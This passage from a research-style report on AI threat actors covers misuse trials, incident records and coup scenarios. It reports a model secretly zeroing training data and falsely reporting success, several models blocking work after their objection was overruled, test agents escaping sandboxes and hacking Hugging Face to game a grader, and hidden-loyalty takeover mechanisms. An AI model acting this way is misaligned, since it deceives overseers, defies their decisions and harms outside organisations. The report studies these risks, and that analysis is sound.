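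Even so, participants with AI often did worse than the models alone, which suggests that a more skilled user could have got more help. Nearly 90% of them reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. The trial is good evidence about an amateur who spends a day or two planning at a desk, but it provides no evidence about whether that person could carry out the plan.

### Novices in a laboratory

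Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

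This design represents a patient person working alone. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, but they received no protocols and could not message anyone for help. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models with the safety classifiers turned off.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated the benefit at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

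*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and traced the result partly to a step they could do entirely on a computer, choosing which DNA pieces to combine. Many readers had taken the result as proof that hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, is a strong barrier. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice, but many had ordered several pieces, and by their final attempt only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

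That rate may overstate how easy the practical work is, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. But bad advice from the models clearly held some participants back, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore describes novices using 2025 models, which are already out of date.

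*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. However, Active Site had given them a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

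Evidence on newer models is thinner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but it also reports a small sample and a significant outlier, so the trial is weak evidence for that conclusion. Because the baseline was Kimi K3, the trial can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available from another model, but not whether either model is more useful than a web search.

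### Experts with a model

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, specialists are likely to gain mainly speed and breadth from AI, while scientists from neighbouring fields could use it to work in a discipline they don't know.

Anthropic tested the second possibility in June with six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models. Their task was to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

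This suggests that a capable team could use AI instead of recruiting a rare specialist, the scenario Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons addresses. But with only six teams, a couple of talented participants could have produced the same ranking. The time saved is also an estimate, because no team worked without the model.

Two other exercises at Anthropic resembled an actual attack more closely. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did better, but one unusually good or bad chemist could distort the results of a comparison group of three. In the other, five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. They rated the model's help as moderate to high on most steps, yet every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not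 confirm that any of them would work.

### The AI system as the adversary

When the AI is the suspected threat actor, the model is the test participant. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed leading models in simulated workplaces where misconduct could do serious harm. They searched for situations that made models misbehave using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor runs the simulation. To estimate how often models misbehaved, they ran each fixed scenario 20 times per model and had another AI model classify the transcripts.

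In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw consent, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it should "intervene subtly". It replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training ran normally but removed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly.

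Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They developed the scenario by looking for failures in a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led other models to fail. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not obviously explain the behaviour, but there are too few runs to be sure. A simulated office also never matches a real one exactly.

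By the method the researchers used for their error bars, a model that committed no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16% in this scenario. A company may run an agent many thousands of times, so even a rate far too low to detect in 20 runs could lead to repeated sabotage.

### Why states, chief executives and governments have no comparable trial

No laboratory can recruit participants with the resources of a state weapons programme, and a realistic trial would itself be a weapons programme. Anthropic's small expert teams are the nearest public substitute. Anthropic relies on judgement when it discusses states directly. It thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it does not believe states are prioritising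 this. Government weapons scientists could run more realistic tests in secret, but outsiders would probably not see the results.

Only a handful of chief executives run leading AI companies, so researchers could not randomly give a model to half of them and compare the outcomes. Experts can grade a laboratory protocol, but they have no answer key for a plan to seize power, because its success depends on how employees, soldiers and courts react. A test of knowledge would also miss what a leader gains when AI replaces unwilling staff.

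The closest experiment is another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, in which the wrongdoer is Marcus, a start-up founder who is closing his company. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It also left a suspicious $35,000 payment to Marcus out of a reply to one investor, and deleted the record of the payment at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the figure.

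This is a useful test of whether a model obeys a dishonest boss, but it does not measure how likely a boss is to be dishonest, because the dishonest intent was written into the simulation. It also assumes that Marcus has to use the standard model, whereas the head of an AI company would not have to.

Researchers could measure some of what AI adds to a government's power, such as how many more phone calls one officer can review in a day with it. But the same figure could apply to an honest police force or an oppressive one. The danger depends on why the police are reviewing the calls, which the experimenters would have to assume.

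Tests of safeguards are more practical. A board could have someone pose as an executive and request an unrestricted model, then check whether staff object and whether the logs record the request. This would show how easily a chief executive could get such a model, but not how much AI would help one seize power.

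## Records of misuse and incidents

Intelligence agencies, criminals and propagandists already use commercial AI models, and developers keep records of those they catch. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of their own models breaking into other organisations' computers. These records help show whether the actors assumed in frameworks and experiments match those found in practice.

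### Who misuses Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). The actors listed include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but not terrorists.

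Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, so counting them would not show how common each kind of actor is. Apart from one case of copying, none involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the report is evidence about what people did with weaker models than those framework writers worry about most.

States appear throughout the incident records. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever security products detected the group's hacking tools, its AI agents reworked the tools. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and its automated research continued while its members were away. But a lone French-speaking activist also ran a month-long campaign using stolen access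 to AI models, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, as Jackson and colleagues had argued in January.

The biological cases differ most from what the frameworks assume. Most frameworks start with a novice, but the people in all five of Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and at least three had state funding or worked for a national programme. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. It points out that open malice is usually a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since capable ones can present weapons research as medicine. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Testing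 amateurs would reveal little about such people, and a filter for bad intentions might miss them.

Other companies' reports describe similar actors. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked hacking groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, and that Iranian groups used it most. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the methods that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group. Google has also published findings on model copying.

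### Rival companies that copy a model

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gave the copying nearly as much prominence as the espionage. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of using networks of fake accounts, stolen payment cards and resellers to collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale. It published totals for five of them:

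| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are a competitor's accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to treat copying as a security threat. There is also a safety argument, since the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic found in its own research that copying a leading model can help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

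Rival companies that copy models don't fit neatly into the six classes of actor. They commit fraud for money, as criminals do, but have the staff and computing power of a large business. RAND's security levels don't stop them, because those levels protect a model's weights and these companies copy the model without accessing its weights. A framework limited to the final attacker would omit them, even though that attacker could use a copied model with weak safeguards.

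### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines how threatening the actor appears, how much the model helped with the harmful request, and how much damage the activity caused or could have caused.

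The researchers add these components, whereas the usual risk formula multiplies them. Multiplication would give a score of zero to an inexperienced user who accidentally built a working cyberweapon with a coding tool, because that user had no harmful intent, while addition would still give a score above zero. A drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

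The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most accounts used the model to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

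Technical skill was a poor predictor of the risk score. Skill is part of the score, so the researchers removed it before checking and found a correlation of 0.28 with the rest, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was also a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. One espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let the AI carry out most of the attack by itself.

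The true relationship between skill and danger may be stronger than it appears in this sample. Skilled attackers may need little help from a model, which would lower their scores even though they are dangerous. The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch, and the most skilled attackers are presumably the best at avoiding detection. Still, cyber thresholds that describe a "moderately skilled" attacker rely on a trait that did little to separate the worst accounts from the rest. Zhang's six-attribute profile is closer to what mattered, because its first attribute is skill in using and altering AI models.

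### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which may be impossible. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Most of the damage came from copies of one internal research model.

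*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into part of OpenAI's network.

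The agents were trying to pass the test. They had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but believed the automatic grader would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The agents behaved as an adversary would, though the incident was in one sense an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and joined it anyway. When OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, they soon set up another, an example of what DHS calls threat shifting. Anthropic's risk reports concentrate on models that sabotage safety research or tamper with their successors, whereas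 these agents were cheating on a test, and much of the harm fell on a company that had no part in it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. Together with OpenAI's account, these reports give the following sequence:

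| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
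| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the independent investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that it was responsible, but nearly eight weeks had passed between the first signs in May and the investigation in July.

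The independent inquiry covered the agents much more fully than the people. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They focused on July 7 to 13 and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Public information about how staff responded to the warnings in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. Legal action may reveal more. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, according to Axios, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

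### Anthropic's models on real systems

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

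The review missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it in August after assembling transcripts to share with METR, and disclosed it on September 9. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which makes them easier to classify as accidents than the attack on Hugging Face. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, classifies the first three as accidents, attributing them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The entry gives planners a cause to fix but doesn't identify a threat actor they should prepare for.

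The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default for these tests.

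On October 9, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged their impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

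The Philadelphia Police Department identified itself as the victim of one incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the event.

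California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The false tip would probably not qualify, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Once a developer notices a minor case like this one, it largely decides when to tell people.

### Governments and companies that target their own people

Several surveillance cases in the September report involve states watching their own populations. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used a single Claude subscription to build software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the software that writes dossiers on individuals. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not disable the finished system, which runs on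 local AI models.

In Iran, two units linked to security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiles but fulfilled many requests for the software used to create them. In China, a user connected to a police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, then produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". The Iranian and Malian cases support the earlier point that much of what an oppressive government wants is ordinary technical work.

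The report also describes cases involving employers and companies. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic had Claude score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Its contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while its customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. Some requests contained sensitive material, including surveillance footage of a person being tracked.

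All of these governments are foreign to Anthropic, and the AI companies it accuses are competitors. None of the surveillance cases involves an American agency. Cases closer to home for Western developers come mostly from other sources, and many involve older kinds of AI:

- In 2020, a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to predict which residents might commit welfare fraud.
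- Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition match, and settled his lawsuit in 2024.
- In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for several Uber drivers who had challenged automated decisions to deactivate their accounts.
- Also in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition on shoppers for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

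Human rights groups had also documented state surveillance well before Anthropic's report. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a Chinese police app in 2019 and showed how officers used it to collect data on people in Xinjiang.

### Why developers see so little of this

Courts and journalists often start with someone who was harmed and work back to the technology, while a developer starts with the requests on its servers and usually never learns what happened afterwards. Williams knew the police had arrested him, but the maker of a face recognition system might see only another successful search.

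Anthropic also has more reason to investigate some users than others. It does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so an account there breaks its rules even if the user never asks for anything harmful, whereas an American police department is a legitimate customer. This probably explains part of why the report includes more foreign governments than domestic ones, though hostile states may also misuse Claude more.

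AI developers write the rules that define misuse, and can change them for particular customers. In 2024, Anthropic began giving selected US agencies exceptions to its usage policy for work such as lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Such exceptions may be justified, but the work they permit would not normally appear in a report about rule-breaking. If an agency runs a model on its own machines, the developer may have nothing to examine.

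OpenAI and Anthropic have published embarrassing details about their own models, but they have not applied the same methods to their leaders. For example, they have not reported how often executives used an unrestricted model or what they asked it to do. Insiders sometimes appear in court records. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

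Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps. A tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to the radio operation, and Anthropic's findings about one spyware vendor match a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The investigators knew whom to look for, and Anthropic had the logs. To investigate its home government in a similar way, a developer would have to accept tips about its own customers and publish what it found.

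### How the records compare with the frameworks

The table compares these records with the company frameworks examined earlier. It lists terrorists and criminals separately because the records cover them so differently, and it adds rival companies.

| Actor | In the records | In the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Common in espionage, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work | Rarely described as the attacker |
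| Criminals | Common | Covered, often vaguely |
| Terrorists | Absent from Anthropic's list of actors | Prominent, especially for biological and chemical weapons |
| Rival companies | Common in the copying of models | Thin, mostly as possible thieves of weights |
| Insiders | Occasional, mainly in court cases | Covered mainly for theft |
| The developer's leaders | No known cases in threat reports | Almost absent |
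| Home government | Found in court rulings and journalism, seldom in threat reports | Almost absent as a source of harm |
| Misaligned AI | Several cases in 2026, mostly during tests | Covered in detail |

Foreign states and rival companies are the clearest examples of actors who appear often in the records but get little attention in the frameworks. A company could reasonably leave out a dating scam because its framework deals with catastrophes, while most of the recorded harm is theft, fraud and spying. That reason is weaker for leaving out a state that surveils an entire population or tries to build missiles. The recorded biological cases also involve state-funded scientists more than the amateurs whom companies usually consider in their tests.

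Terrorists, by contrast, are absent from the list. This does not prove that they pose little danger, because a group planning a biological attack may try only once and has every reason to hide. The same applies to a company leader or government that uses AI to seize power. Developers' public threat reports go back only to February 2024. If such seizures happened at a steady rate, a record of none between then and September 2026 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of slightly more than one a year. The empty record is therefore almost no evidence about an event that might happen once a century. Companies already assess biological terrorism without waiting for a case, so a lack of recorded cases cannot by itself justify leaving out their own leaders.

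## Surveys and scenarios about governments and company leaders

Trials and incident records contain little about chief executives or governments that use AI to take power. Researchers who want to judge that danger have instead mostly asked experts to compare it with other risks, or worked through how an attempt might succeed and where it might fail.

### The MIT survey

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

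For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in". Participants made these estimates once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming that both took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

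Power centralisation ranked fourth for average severity, with 3.47 out of 5, behind three risks that scored 3.49. The table gives the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for those four risks and for misaligned AI.

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or failure | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
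| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

Precautions lowered the estimate for power centralisation by seven points, the smallest fall in the table. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Yet the company frameworks compared earlier have thresholds for weapons but none specifically for a seizure of power.

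The 18% is for a category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which also covers a few companies growing very rich while everyone else falls behind, so it can't be read as the chance of a coup. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens would fit better under another heading, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. No figure from this survey can therefore be used as the term for company leaders or home governments in the formula for added risk.

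The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Participants rated only risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one, and those who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. The 95% interval for power centralisation is 12% to 25%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for AI catastrophes by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though at least one used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that power centralisation was among the risks experts disagreed about more, because there are no historical frequencies on which to base estimates. The survey is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but good evidence that people who work on AI risk take the concentration of power about as seriously as weapons.

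### Who the experts held responsible

Experts considered developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (those who make or enforce rules for AI) most responsible for nearly all the risks. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and agreed that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

A responsibility score combined an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its contribution to the harm. A high score for governments could therefore mean that they ought to prevent the harm or that they would help cause it. This ambiguity hardly matters for biological weapons, because few people expect regulators to build them. For power centralisation, the score doesn't show whether the experts thought developers and governments should prevent the harm, would help cause it, or both.

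Saeri and colleagues mostly explain the danger through incentives. A developer that slows down for safety bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit, and companies may press governments for weaker rules. They also cite the idea that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces their labour, without anyone plotting it. An assessor can't learn from these explanations what a hostile chief executive or president might do.

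*AI and the Future of National Security*, a smaller survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, dealt more directly with the relationship between companies and the state. It drew on 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they worried that the US government's dependence on the AI industry's expertise exposes it to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the companies it regulates. The survey also found that the government cannot verify what leading AI companies claim about their systems. If so, a company's leaders could hide a dangerous advantage from the government without elaborate measures.

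### Five AI threats to Australia

In 2025, 64 experts assessed five AI threats to Australia using the method behind the UK's national risk assessment. The project came from Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that describes its work on humanity's long-term future in *Horizon 2* (2025). The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) lists the threats. The last column of the table below shows who or what would cause the harm.

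| Threat | What happens | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | Users rely on an AI agent that is incompetent or invents things | An accident |
| Unauthorised AI behaviour | An agent pursues other goals or exceeds its authority | The AI system |
| Open-weight model misuse | Somebody removes a downloadable model's safeguards or adds dangerous abilities | Anyone with a copy |
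| Access to dangerous capabilities | AI makes cyberattacks or CBRN weapons available to more people | A wider range of outsiders |
| Loss of control | A model copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment | The AI system, after a developer's failure |

Experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost) within five years. They rated access to dangerous capabilities the most likely, at 40% to 50%. They expected that, if it happened, it would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year in Australia. They put loss of control at 10% to 20%. Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, considered the government's existing measures inadequate.

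The list names no hostile company leader, insider or Australian official. AI companies appear only as careless owners of systems that escape their control. Foreign states could fit under misuse, but no listed threat is specifically about them. The definition of harm makes some of these omissions harder to notice. If a government used AI to silence its critics, this might kill nobody and cost little, so it would fall below the threshold even if it ended free elections.

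Some of this follows from the project's purpose, which was to find out whether Australian regulators had gaps in their coverage of general-purpose AI. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* quotes Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, who argued that rules should match each risk to the person best able to manage it. That is a sensible way to divide work among businesses and regulators, but it works less well when the person best able to manage a risk might also cause it.

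### Predictions about a terrorist attack

Research on terrorism shows how much more detailed the analysis of an actor can be once assessors agree to consider it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. It also includes two hypothetical scenarios and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

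After an attack, investigators could test such predictions by finding out which model the attackers used and how they got it. Predictions about a coup through hidden changes to an AI system would be harder to check, since the public might never learn how the coup happened and the winners would control any inquiry.

Specialists also disagree about which terrorist uses of AI matter most. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as CBRN weapons and hire experts in terrorism. Companies may therefore be neglecting some terrorist methods, even though terrorists are a well-studied threat actor. The Belfer Center's analysis includes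 developers and governments, but as parties whose errors help a terrorist.

### Forethought's three mechanisms

The main scenario study of leaders as threat actors is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this. The study concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

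The first mechanism is replacing staff with AI that obeys one person. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse an order, go on strike or warn others. AI that can do their jobs removes that obstacle. The leader does not have to announce a plan to abolish democracy. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots will follow illegal orders.

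The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty, in which someone trains an AI system to advance one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone else. Forethought considers company executives the greatest danger here. A chief executive whose AI systems had taken over most of the company's research could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation. Few people would have to know, because the AI systems would be doing most of the work. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and a later version could end up in government offices or military equipment.

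The third is exclusive access to powerful abilities. Rising costs, faster research by AI and government centralisation could leave one project far ahead of the rest. Managers in that project might restrict the most dangerous abilities for good safety reasons, while executives or senior officials demanded unmonitored access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the copies used computing power as efficiently as the brain. Because they would work about five times as many hours as people do, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. Whoever controlled them could use them to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign.

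The mechanisms can reinforce each other. Obedient AI systems that do research could install hidden loyalties in other systems, which could then give the leader's opponents bad advice. In Forethought's longest example, a fictional official called Nathan Reeves runs a single US government AI project. He replaces its researchers with AI that answers to him and has it build a hidden loyalty into every later system. The armed forces then deploy those systems, and Reeves uses combat robots to surround the White House.

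| Mechanism | Who could use it | What it requires | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI staff | Heads of state, commanders, company executives | AI able to replace people in important institutions, and wide deployment there | AI that puts the law above its boss; divided command of military systems |
| Hidden loyalties | Mainly company executives; also officials, senior employees and foreign states | Access to training, few witnesses and audits that miss the loyalty | Audits of models, data and code; separate development teams; several suppliers |
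| Exclusive access | Company executives, heads of state, senior officials | A large lead over rivals, or a few people who control the best models | Shared access for staff, auditors and legislators; logs that several parties review |

### Safeguards that a leader cannot simply remove

Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how their models behave, and into contracts with governments. Contract terms matter more where laws exempt official activity, as California's and the EU's partly do. Forethought also wants security that stops senior executives from obtaining an unrestricted model or altering its training, and a team of testers to check these defences by trying to do both.

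Forethought also asks each AI project to assess the risk of an AI-enabled coup and publish a redacted version of the assessment, which would include company leaders and governments as possible culprits. Anthropic similarly recommends controls on AI companies' chief executives.

Forethought accepts that a leader who wants power can remove the safeguards first, but argues that removing some of them requires someone else's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and a board or legislature that loses access to information has reason to object. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would attempt a coup only if it became easy. Finally, powerful people who don't know which of them will be in a position to seize control all have an interest in making sure nobody can.

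The argument about opportunists is the most persuasive of these. Ordinary security works similarly, since a locked cash drawer deters many people who would never plan a robbery. The appeal to shared interest is weaker once a leader knows who is ahead.

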